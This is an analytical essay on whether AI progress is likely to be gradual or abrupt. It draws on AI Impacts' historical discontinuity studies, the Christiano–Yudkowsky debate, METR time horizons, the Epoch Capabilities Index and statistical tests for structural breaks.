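The jump was large even by a rough calculation. Explosive potency relative to TNT rose from 0.5 to 2 by doubling once every 500 years. At that rate, the roughly eleven doublings from 2 to 4,500 would have taken some 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gets about 7,000 years from its own records, and more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the trend. Progress also sped up afterward. According to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015), the best explosive by 1960 was 5 million times as potent as TNT, which is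 another ten doublings in fifteen years.

AI Impacts thinks the jump happened because nuclear reactions involve vastly more energy than chemical ones. Any technology that switched from chemical to nuclear reactions would probably see a similar leap. AI Impacts considers this a better explanation than the common one, which is that a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material before it can sustain itself.

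When nuclear weapons arrived in 1945, explosive power per kilogram jumped, but explosive power per dollar may not have. In 2014 dollars, building one more nuclear bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including a share of the Manhattan Project's costs. A ton of TNT had cost about $10,500 in 1920. The comparison is rough and makes nuclear weapons look relatively expensive, because it counts the whole nuclear bomb but only the filling of a conventional one.

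### Two ways across the Atlantic

In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a converted bomber across the Atlantic at 106 knots, about four times the speed of the record-holding liner. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) counts this as a jump of 351 years. Ships had held every earlier speed record for the crossing. The jump was so large because planes had been getting faster for sixteen years before one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909, but the earliest planes flew only hundreds of feet. If the Wrights' plane could have crossed the ocean at its top speed, it would have been six years ahead of the trend, too little for AI Impacts to count.

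The intercontinental missile had even less chance of arriving gradually. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so how far it goes depends on how fast it is launched. On a flat Earth without air, the greatest distance it can reach is

range = v²/g

where v is the launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. To cover 1,600 miles, the missile has to leave at about 5 kilometres per second, which makes its average speed over the ocean about 7,000 knots. The existing record, set by an airliner in 1945, was 288 knots. So the first ballistic missile to cross the Atlantic was bound to beat it more than twentyfold. The Soviet R-7 of 1957 probably averaged around 10,000 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* calculates that a missile slow enough to keep the jump under a century would have come down within 300 kilometres.

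Both are threshold crossings. The record followed the old technology until the new one had enough range, then switched to the new one's speed. Two smooth curves can produce a jump of any size this way if the new technology is already much faster when its range becomes sufficient. Grace pointed out that someone watching rockets could have predicted the missile's jump. The record itself would not have helped, since it contained only ships and planes.

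For AI, this suggests looking for abilities that are improving quickly but are still unusable because of another shortcoming, such as unreliability. But while the width of the Atlantic was well known in 1957, forecasters seldom know how reliable an AI system must be before companies give it a whole job.

### A ship that was 400, 40 or 11 years early

The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* puts it 416 years ahead of an exponential trend by cargo capacity and 407 years ahead by weight. AI Impacts had no long series for ships in general, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships instead. That seems reasonable, because three years before the launch, the world's largest ship was only about 4% bigger than the largest warship.

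But warships had been growing faster than an exponential. A hyperbola fits their capacity better:

capacity = (1/(c × year + d))^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants, with c negative, so the denominator shrinks over time and reaches zero in about 1869, when the curve goes to infinity. Against this curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years early by capacity, and about 13 by weight using a similar curve. Those were nearly the largest jumps possible, because if the curve reaches every ship size by 1869, a ship that sailed in 1858 can't be much more than 11 years early. The hyperbola also removes all eleven jumps that the Royal Navy's ships show against the usual trend.

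The hyperbola fit the past well but was absurd as a forecast, since it predicted infinitely large ships in 1869. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* separately measured the ship by length and put the jump at about 40 years. That is probably the most useful figure, because other shipbuilders took about that long to build anything bigger, but nobody could have calculated it in 1858. The 400-year figure wrongly assumes that the old pace would have continued.

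The *Great Eastern* did not move the trend either. Its owners never filled its holds, lost money for years and sold it for laying telegraph cables, while other ships went on growing from their old size. It was one very large ship that somebody had the money and ambition to build, not a step or a change of slope in the trend. A company could likewise build a hugely expensive AI system that sets a record nobody else comes near for years.

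### What tends to follow a jump

Grace counted a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of the 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace inferred that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely. She warned that her counts might be a bit off and that somebody should check this quick observation before relying on it.

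The count shows that sharp changes of pace usually come with a jump, but not that jumps usually bring a change of pace. The study found 88 jumps of ten years or more in 20 trends, and many of them may have been followed by no change of pace. Part of the link may also come from the method. If progress speeds up between two records that are decades apart, the later record will be far above the old trend line and will count as a jump, even if nothing abrupt happened.

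A faster pace can also end. The record height for a structure had taken seven thousand years to rise from 5 metres to 13. Then the Egyptians built five record-breaking pyramids in about a century, the last of them 146.5 metres tall. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the investigation, later wrote in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022) that, in his experience, the first version of a major invention is almost always terrible. Alcock and Brown's first nonstop transatlantic flight ended in a crash landing in Ireland. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message and failed within weeks. A ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words, so the 2,085-year jump in the table applies only to short messages.

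Korzekwa found that progress then tends to speed up. The speed of crossing the Atlantic doubled in roughly 300 years under sail, in about 50 years under steam, and twice in less than 40 years by air. He also found that rapid but less famous progress often came before a major invention. Doctors treating syphilis already had a drug they called the "magic bullet" when penicillin arrived, and AI Impacts found no jump ahead of the trend in American syphilis deaths. Experts also often disagreed about what would work until somebody did it, and some Manhattan Project scientists expected the bomb to fail entirely.

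Korzekwa thought there was about an even chance that at least one of these patterns was mostly wrong. Most of his examples had started out as candidates for the jump study, so they share its bias. His counterexamples include the first nuclear weapons, which were devastating in use, and computer hardware, which improved very steadily through several changes of underlying technology. If the patterns hold for AI, a feeble first demonstration shouldn't be very reassuring, because the next versions may improve fast. Disagreement among experts would also be weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because they would argue right up to the end.

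### The two trends from AI

Only two of the trends come from AI, and neither had a jump of even ten years.

In chess, part of the four-year jump in 2008 came from a change in the test. The Swedish association that rates chess programs moved some of them to a much faster computer just as a new version of the program Rybka took the lead. Ratings also rose sharply on other lists that had kept the same hardware, so Rybka's gain was real. But anyone who looked only at the Swedish list would have attributed the hardware's share of the jump to better software.

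The other trend is image recognition. In 2010 and 2011, every team in the annual ImageNet competition mislabelled at least a quarter of the images. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%, and many researchers date the boom in deep learning to that result. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet only three years ahead of trend on the raw error rate. But the raw rate is probably a poor scale, because cutting errors from 2% to 1% is harder than cutting them from 50% to 49%, and both count as one point. AlexNet was four years ahead on the logarithm of the error rate and six on its reciprocal. All three figures rest on only two years of earlier results, which are barely enough to establish a trend.

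These numbers look small partly because jumps are measured in years of progress at the old rate, so the same improvement counts as a larger jump when the old trend was slow. Explosives had been doubling every few centuries, while AI indicators move much faster. At the seven-month doubling time of METR's time horizons, a model would have to be 17 doublings ahead of trend, a factor of more than 100,000, to count as even a ten-year jump, and 171 doublings ahead to count as a large one. A jump of one or two years could matter a great deal in AI, but AI Impacts would not have counted it.

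### Does the record favour gradual AI?

The best-known argument about this is between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects fairly gradual progress, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects something much more abrupt. They debated it at length in 2021, but Yudkowsky had already argued a version of it with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson thought the AI revolution would be gradual, like the agricultural and industrial ones.

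Christiano counts the change as "gradual" if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be far faster than anything in economic history. He expects the gradual path because so many people are trying to build and sell AI that a slightly worse but still extremely valuable version should come before one good enough to transform the economy. He gave the abrupt alternative about a 30% chance.

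The historical record supports him. Large jumps were uncommon even in a sample that AI Impacts chose by looking for them, and they were rarer still in measures close to a product's main purpose. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers a plausible reason: people search hardest for improvements in the measures they care about most, and they can usually find plenty of small ones. Nuclear weapons, the most dramatic case, fit this explanation surprisingly well. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that the wartime bombs, including the cost of the Manhattan Project, cost about as much per death as firebombing. Nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper than firebombing only by 1950, once the United States had more than a hundred of them. Developers now put enormous effort into AI, so on this view they should already have found most of the easy leaps.

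Yudkowsky's best reply is that this evidence is about the wrong thing. As Grace explained in 2015, his comparison of AI to nuclear physics refers to what happens inside a single pile of uranium as somebody adds more of it, not to the jump in explosive power. Each splitting atom causes, on average, k others to split. If k is 0.99, a reaction that starts with one atom dies out, but if k is 1.01, the thousandth round involves about 21,000 atoms. An increase of only 2% in k is therefore enough to start a runaway reaction. If AI systems that improve AI behave in a similar way, capability could rise smoothly until a small further gain set off an explosion, and counting jumps in ship sizes would not help anyone predict it.

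In the 2021 discussion, Christiano responded by asking why a group of AIs working entirely on their own would cross a threshold from almost no progress to suddenly very rapid progress. AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is excellent at it, and the mediocre AI would already be speeding up research alongside human scientists. A gradualist can add that people could tell similar stories about a missing trick for solar panels or fusion reactors. If such stories were often true, abrupt progress would be more common in the historical record.

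Yudkowsky's side also objects that, after the event, somebody can nearly always find a measure on which progress was smooth. Cost per ton of TNT is one such measure for the atomic bomb, and the hyperbola is another for the *Great Eastern*. But a strategist in 1940 would have learned nothing about the world after 1945 by extending the trend in the cost of explosives, and might have learned a lot from the energy released by splitting uranium. This is a strong objection to any claim that progress is *always* smooth on some measure, since hardly anything could refute such a claim. Christiano fairly responded by asking for predictions in advance. Yudkowsky kept saying that the success of AlphaGo, the program that beat a world-class Go player in 2016, should have surprised people with Christiano's view. Christiano said it hadn't particularly surprised him, and wanted to bet on something that had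 not happened yet.

Christiano seems right that sudden leaps are unusual in measures that many people are working hard to improve. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts the default chance of a large jump quite low, and finds the arguments that AGI is an exception uncompelling, though "not decisively so". The historical record is much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's threshold, because planes and missiles show that smooth improvement can produce a sudden result, and none of the 38 trends tracks a technology that could do the research on its own successor.

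## Is there a scale on which AI capability can be plotted over time?

AI Impacts could put AlexNet three, four or six years ahead of trend, depending on how it scaled the error rate. Newer AI systems are harder to plot, because most tests become too easy for them within a few years. METR and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, have built scales meant to last longer. METR measures time horizons, and Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into one score. Both scales are good enough to rank models and to show rapid progress over several years, but by spring 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough.

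### Why single tests run out

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a score, usually the percentage that a model solves. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the leading models solve nearly all the problems and the score no longer separates them. Researchers then move to a harder test, and its percentages can't be compared with the old ones.

A test that is too hard or too easy for two models is of little use for comparing them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although the second was much more capable. OpenAI's much newer o1 and o3 would both get almost full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

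Even between those extremes, the score distorts the pace of progress. If a model's ability rose by the same amount every year, its score on a typical benchmark might go from 5% to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Anyone who plotted only those scores would think progress had sped up and then slowed down.

### Measuring tasks in human working time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first time horizons, which are based on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

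To get the human times, METR recruited professionals with about five years of experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person finishes in 30 minutes and another in two hours, the length is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes. Researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks for which METR had no usable attempts.

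Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the task's human length, β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half.

For example, suppose a model solves 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Those rates are equally far from 50%, so the curve crosses 50% halfway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale, at √(15 × 240) = 60 minutes. The model has a one-hour horizon and a β of about 0.6. It should solve 80% of 12-minute tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks, and 14% of eight-hour tasks, according to the same curve.

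A one-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work unaided. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that when AI agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeds at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

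### The readings, and a ruler that is too short

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. From there to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues put the seven-month doubling time more exactly at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measurement, with 228 tasks. It had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. The estimated doubling times were these:

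| Models included | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with original readings for the oldest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year. A doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17.

Some of the faster pace came from changing the tasks. On the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lowering the early models' horizons and raising the later ones' makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. But the change of tasks can't explain all of the faster pace, because the pace since 2024 is also much faster on the original tasks.

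Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours in version 1.1 of METR's estimates. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, now listed at about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, at 16 hours or more. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the 2019–2025 trend would have reached a little under 20 hours only at the end of 2026.

These last readings are very uncertain. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13. That is 3.7 doublings, or eleven months of progress at 89 days per doubling and two years at the older pace. The upper end is especially uncertain because it depends on the tasks a model fails, and the best models fail few of METR's tasks. Errors in the task set tend to shift all models' horizons in the same direction, so the slope is more certain than any single horizon, but this helps less when only the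 newest models are near the top of the range.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged task set nearly saturated. When METR added Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. A headline on its website describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned in April that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. The chart effectively stopped a month later; *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the series ended with Mythos Preview.

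Adding longer tasks is the obvious fix, but timing people on them takes a lot of work. METR has typically collected about four human attempts per task. For a task that takes a working month, or 167 hours, four attempts would take 668 hours, so four such tasks would need more human work than the whole original study. Even in version 1.1, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *BRIDGE* (2026) explores predicting human times from AI models' performance, which would require less human work. That could extend the scale, but the human times would no longer be an independent check on the AI results.

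### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), doesn't need human times. It adapts item-response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who answered different questions. Ho and colleagues model each result as

expected score = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores on it rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Only the scores are known, and the fitting procedure looks for the values of θ, a and b that best reproduce all of them together.

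This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and a new model scores 73% on a hard one. A third model scores 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. To keep the arithmetic simple, let both slopes be 1.

- σ(2) is 88%, so the third model is 2 units above the easy test's difficulty.
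- σ(−1) is 27%, so it is 1 unit below the hard test's difficulty. The hard test is therefore 3 units harder.
- The old model is level with the easy test, and since σ(1) is 73%, the new one is 1 unit above the hard test.

The new model is therefore 4 units more capable than the old one, and should score about 98% if it took the easy test.

The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, but no release dates or information about computing power. The estimated abilities of the best models rise in a nearly straight line over time, and the method does not assume that trend.

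The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as with temperature scales. Epoch AI sets them by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. It requires at least four benchmark results per model and refits everything as new results come in, so an old model's score can change even if nobody has retested it.

Epoch AI found that AI capability improved at different rates before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI put the later trend at 14 points a year and the trend for the best models without reasoning training at 6. The table compares some record-setting models with the later trend line.

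| Released | Model | ECI | 90% interval | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 141.0 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 (fixed) | – | 150.1 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | 154.1 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 160.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 162.0 |

Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record. The trend line for that week was at about 168, and 90% of new record-holders were expected to score between 164 and 174. Fable 5.2 was at the top of that range, about five months ahead of the trend line.

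### Are the tasks like real work?

In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its human completion times come from too few people. He notes that people often post the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

METR's own research supports much of the complaint about realism. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works, and found that among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. According to its *Notes*, METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code fixes that passed the automatic tests in a well-known benchmark.

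The human times are also for people who are new to a project. On a few of METR's own coding problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and AI performance was about what would be expected from the contractors' times. At that ratio, a five-hour horizon might correspond to 17 to 60 minutes of work by someone who knows the project well.

METR's best defence is that the trend can be right even if the horizon lengths are wrong. If every horizon were ten times too long, correcting them would lower the trend line by 3.3 doublings. That would delay any given milestone by about 23 months at the old pace, or ten at the recent one, but the growth rate would stay the same. AI also improved at much the same rate on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. But even the messier tasks were tidy by the standards of most jobs, and Kwa and colleagues could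 not rule out a meaningfully slower trend across all of a software engineer's work. Witkin's objection therefore seems decisive against reading a horizon as the amount of a job that AI can take over, but weaker against the claim of rapid growth.

His point about the human times matters more now that models have improved. On the two sets of longer tasks, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and the failures don't count toward a task's length. The failures also suggest that a 50% success rate is closer to human performance than it sounds. More importantly, METR has only estimated the lengths of most of the long tasks that now determine a leading model's horizon. If it has overestimated the longest ones, the newest models' horizons are too long while GPT-4's is almost unaffected, so growth looks faster than it is.

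The ECI also has a realism problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Do the tests favour what AI is already good at?

The choice of benchmarks can bias the comparison between AI and people in either direction. Kwa and colleagues report that some benchmark makers removed questions that the best models of the time could answer, which makes AI look worse next to people. But researchers also prefer tests that a computer can mark. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that a computer can mark all of METR's tasks, and that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best on such tasks. AI may therefore be improving fastest on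 the kinds of tasks used to measure it.

Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves also doubles its weight in their method. Developers can train for particular benchmarks or publish only their best results. To counter selective publication, Epoch runs tests itself and uses independent leaderboards. That doesn't help if nobody has a good test for some important skill, and that objection still seems largely unanswered.

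Some evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond the ECI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that the time humans needed to answer questions about videos barely predicted AI success on them, and a 2026 study that found human completion time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon like the one measured in software may not exist for some other kinds of work. METR did find similar exponential trends in several other fields, though at very different levels.

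### Half the time is not very often

Most employers would not accept a worker who failed half of all assignments. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter than those for 50%, but grew at the same pace, doubling every 204 days. Each horizon would therefore be reached at 80% reliability about 16 months later than at 50% if the old pace holds, and about seven months later if horizons double every 89 days.

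The size of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons depends on the curve used to model success rates. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that METR has since put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at about 55 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 20, a ratio of less than three. That is close to the ratio one would expect if each further minute of human work in a task carried the same chance of failure. On that assumption, the hypothetical model with a one-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, instead of the 12 that METR's formula gave.

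The choice of curve matters even more at higher reliability. The same model's 99% horizon would be 52 seconds with the constant failure rate and about 18 seconds with METR's formula. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. This gap matters because much of AI's economic effect may depend on how quickly models get from 80% to 99% reliability.

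### Is one doubling as big as the next?

A scale with unequal steps can rank models correctly and still be useless for judging how fast they improve. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal steps. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but one more point on a benchmark could be a trivial gain or an enormous one. He argues that for a task like making scientific breakthroughs, *any* success rate above zero would be transformative, and later improvements would matter much less.

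METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating the shape of the relationship from METR's data, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are a factor of ten. Their corrected horizons for some GPT-4-era models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. METR calculates those intervals by resampling the tasks and attempts but fits the same kind of curve each time, so the intervals leave out uncertainty about the curve itself. Difficulty may not rise evenly beyond 30 hours, either.

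METR's chart still seems to show the trend in models' ability on METR's tasks well, even where the minutes on its axis are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also produces an ability score for each model, before any conversion into minutes. Rescaled to fit METR's chart, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. (R² is the share of variation in one quantity that another accounts for, and 1 is a perfect match.)

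The ECI has equal steps by construction, in that ten more ECI points always multiply a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. This only partly answers Lewis's argument, because the equality depends on the assumed S-shape, and Epoch AI warns that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the ECI. His argument means that neither scale can be read as a distance to transformative AI, but a scale can still be used to check whether models are gaining on a broad set of tests faster than they used to.

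### Do the two scales confirm each other?

Ho and colleagues compared their ability scores with the logarithm of METR's horizons. They fitted a straight line to about 60% of the models and got an R² of 0.85 on the rest. The median R² for single benchmarks was 0.62. Epoch therefore suggested a rough conversion of five points per doubling of the horizon when it launched the ECI.

At that rate, 14 points a year is one doubling every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure for models since 2023. This agreement is partly circular, because Epoch worked out the conversion by comparing the ECI with METR's horizons.

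The correlation itself is more informative, since the two groups use different tests and the ECI doesn't use human completion times. It makes it unlikely that the trend is an accident of METR's 170 tasks. But newer models are better at nearly everything, so almost any two measures of AI capability will correlate strongly. The two scales match less well on a harder test, which is comparing models that are close in ability. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both have an ECI of 150, while METR gives Opus 4.5 a horizon about 50% longer. The wide intervals could explain the difference. Specialisation could too, since Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models do better on coding tests, and worse on tests with images, than their overall scores predict.

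The ECI and METR's horizons also share their main weakness, which is that both consist largely of self-contained problems with clear answers. Developers have strong reasons to train for such problems. If AI is improving more slowly at messy work, the two scales would still agree, and both would overstate progress on that work. Their agreement is good evidence of a broad ability that shows up across many tests, but very little evidence about work that neither covers.

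Using the conversion to continue METR's series, which has stopped, would also mean extrapolating beyond the tasks METR used. Fable 5.2 is 24 ECI points above GPT-5, which converts to nearly five doublings of GPT-5's three-and-a-half-hour horizon, or around 100 hours. METR's longest task takes a person about 30 hours.

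## What evidence separates a trend from a single jump?

The ECI and METR's time horizons have both risen faster since 2024. This could be a lasting change of slope, or a one-time jump spread over enough releases to look like a faster trend. Statisticians have worked on this problem since at least 1960, mostly with economic data. Their tests need more data than AI indicators usually provide, so telling the two apart depends largely on what caused the faster pace and whether that cause can continue.

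### One equation for the rival explanations

A single regression covers all the possibilities:

y = a + b·t + c·[t ≥ τ] + d·(t − τ)·[t ≥ τ] + noise

Here y is the indicator, on a scale where steady progress makes a straight line, and t is time in years. The old trend starts at a and rises by b each year. The break comes at date τ, and the bracket [t ≥ τ] equals 0 before that date and 1 from then on. c is the size of the step, and d is the slope added after the break. If c and d are both zero, the old trend continues. A pure step has a positive c and a d of zero, a pure change of slope has a c of zero and a positive d, and a break can also combine the two.

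Medical researchers use the same equation to judge whether a new policy or treatment worked. According to *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies*, the method's main strength is that it separates the effect of an intervention from change that would have happened anyway. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, which deals with learning losses from school closures during the pandemic, puts the minimum at two measurements on each side of the break. With only two on each side, the fitted lines pass through every point, leaving no errors from which to estimate the noise.

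### An invented example

Suppose an indicator has been rising by 15 points a year, and single readings scatter around that trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. Then a new kind of model comes out. The table shows how far above the old trend the indicator should be if the release raised it by 8 points at once, doubled its yearly rise, or did both.

| Months after the break | Old trend continues | Step of 8 | Doubled slope | Both |
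|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 1.25 | 9.25 |
| 6 | 0 | 8 | 7.5 | 15.5 |
| 12 | 0 | 8 | 15 | 23 |

If the scatter follows a bell curve and an explanation predicts m, the probability of a reading near y is proportional to

exp(−(y − m)² / (2 × 3²))

and dividing this number for one explanation by the number for another gives the likelihood ratio.

A reading of 8 at month 6 is about 35 times more probable with a step than if the old trend had continued, so something has probably changed. But the reading is only 1.01 times more probable with a step than with a doubled slope. The lines for the step and the doubled slope cross at c/d = 8/15 of a year, or 6.4 months, so almost any reading around that time fits both about equally well.

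At month 12 the doubled slope predicts a reading of 15, which is 7 points more than the step predicts. A reading of 15 would therefore favour the doubled slope by exp(49/18), or about 15 to 1. But even if the slope has doubled, there is a 12% chance that noise will put the month 12 reading closer to the step's prediction. At month 18 the predictions are 14.5 points apart, and a reading on the doubled-slope line would favour the doubled slope by more than 100,000 to 1.

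The 15 to 1 ratio also depends on having fixed the step at 8 points beforehand, since a step of 15 would have predicted the month-12 reading perfectly. An early reading can rule out a step of 15, which would appear in full by month 1, when a doubled slope would have added only about 1 point. The forecaster also has to know the old slope. If it was really 18 points a year instead of 15, a step of 8 would put the indicator 11 points above the supposed old line after a year, nearly halfway between the two predictions of 8 and 15.

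### What goes wrong when the data pick the date

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a break at a known date in 1960. The analyst fits one line to all the data and adds up the squared errors, S₀, then fits separate lines before and after the date and adds up their squared errors, S₁. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the improvement has to be larger than noise would usually produce. The test statistic is

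F = ((S₀ − S₁)/k) / (S₁/(n − m))

where n is the number of data points, k is the number of parameters that may change at the break, and m is the total number of parameters in the two-line fit. Suppose 20 points give an S₀ of 300 and an S₁ of 200. With k = 2 and m = 4, F is 50/12.5 = 4. If nothing had changed, an F that large would turn up about 4% of the time.

That 4% is correct only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. Hansen (1992) gives the example of the 1974 oil shock. Economists believe it slowed growth because growth slowed afterwards, so they can't use the same data to test whether 1974 was a turning point. Somebody who looks at a chart, finds the most suspicious bend and runs a Chow test there has in effect run the test at every date and reported the strongest result. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.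 Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still far above 5%.

In 1960, the statistician Richard Quandt suggested making this search explicit by computing F at every possible date and taking the largest. But nobody knew how large the largest F would get by chance. Donald Andrews worked out the general answer in 1993. The textbook chapter *Nonstationarity II* gives the 5% threshold as 4.71 when three parameters may change and the search covers the middle 70% of the data. For a date fixed in advance, the threshold would be about 2.6 in a large sample.

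Even the corrected thresholds can be too lenient with short series. The textbook chapter tests a model of American GDP growth and gets a largest F of 6.65, in the last quarter of 1980, which passes the 1% threshold. In his lecture notes *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) tests a different model of GDP growth and picks the same quarter. His result is also significant at the 1% level by Andrews's tables. But when he simulated the test on artificial data without a break, results that large came up 10.6% of the time. He had about 200 quarters of data, whereas fewer than 20 models have set records on the ECI.

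The date of a break can be very uncertain. Hansen's 90% interval for the GDP break runs from 1979 to 1982 by one method, and from 1981 to 2011 by another that is meant to be safer for small breaks.

For AI, though, the worst problem with these tests is probably that they are weakest at the end of a series. Analysts usually don't look for breaks in the first and last 15% of the data, because a line through two or three points can have almost any slope. In a four-year series, that leaves out the latest seven months, the period people want to know about. Andrews later designed a test for that stretch, which compares the latest errors with those in every earlier stretch of the same length. But with only ten earlier stretches, the latest will have the largest errors about one time in eleven by chance.

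### More than one break, and trends that wander

A series can also break several times. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method by choosing all the break dates together to minimize the total squared error. Trying every combination of dates quickly becomes impractical, but 100 data points contain at most 5,050 segments, so an algorithm can fit each segment once and then find the best way to join them.

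Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, recommend first testing for no breaks against any number up to a limit such as five, with a threshold that allows for the wider search, and only then testing whether one more break improves the fit enough to include it. An analyst who starts by testing for a single break may find nothing if progress speeds up for two years and then returns to its old rate, because one break describes that series poorly.

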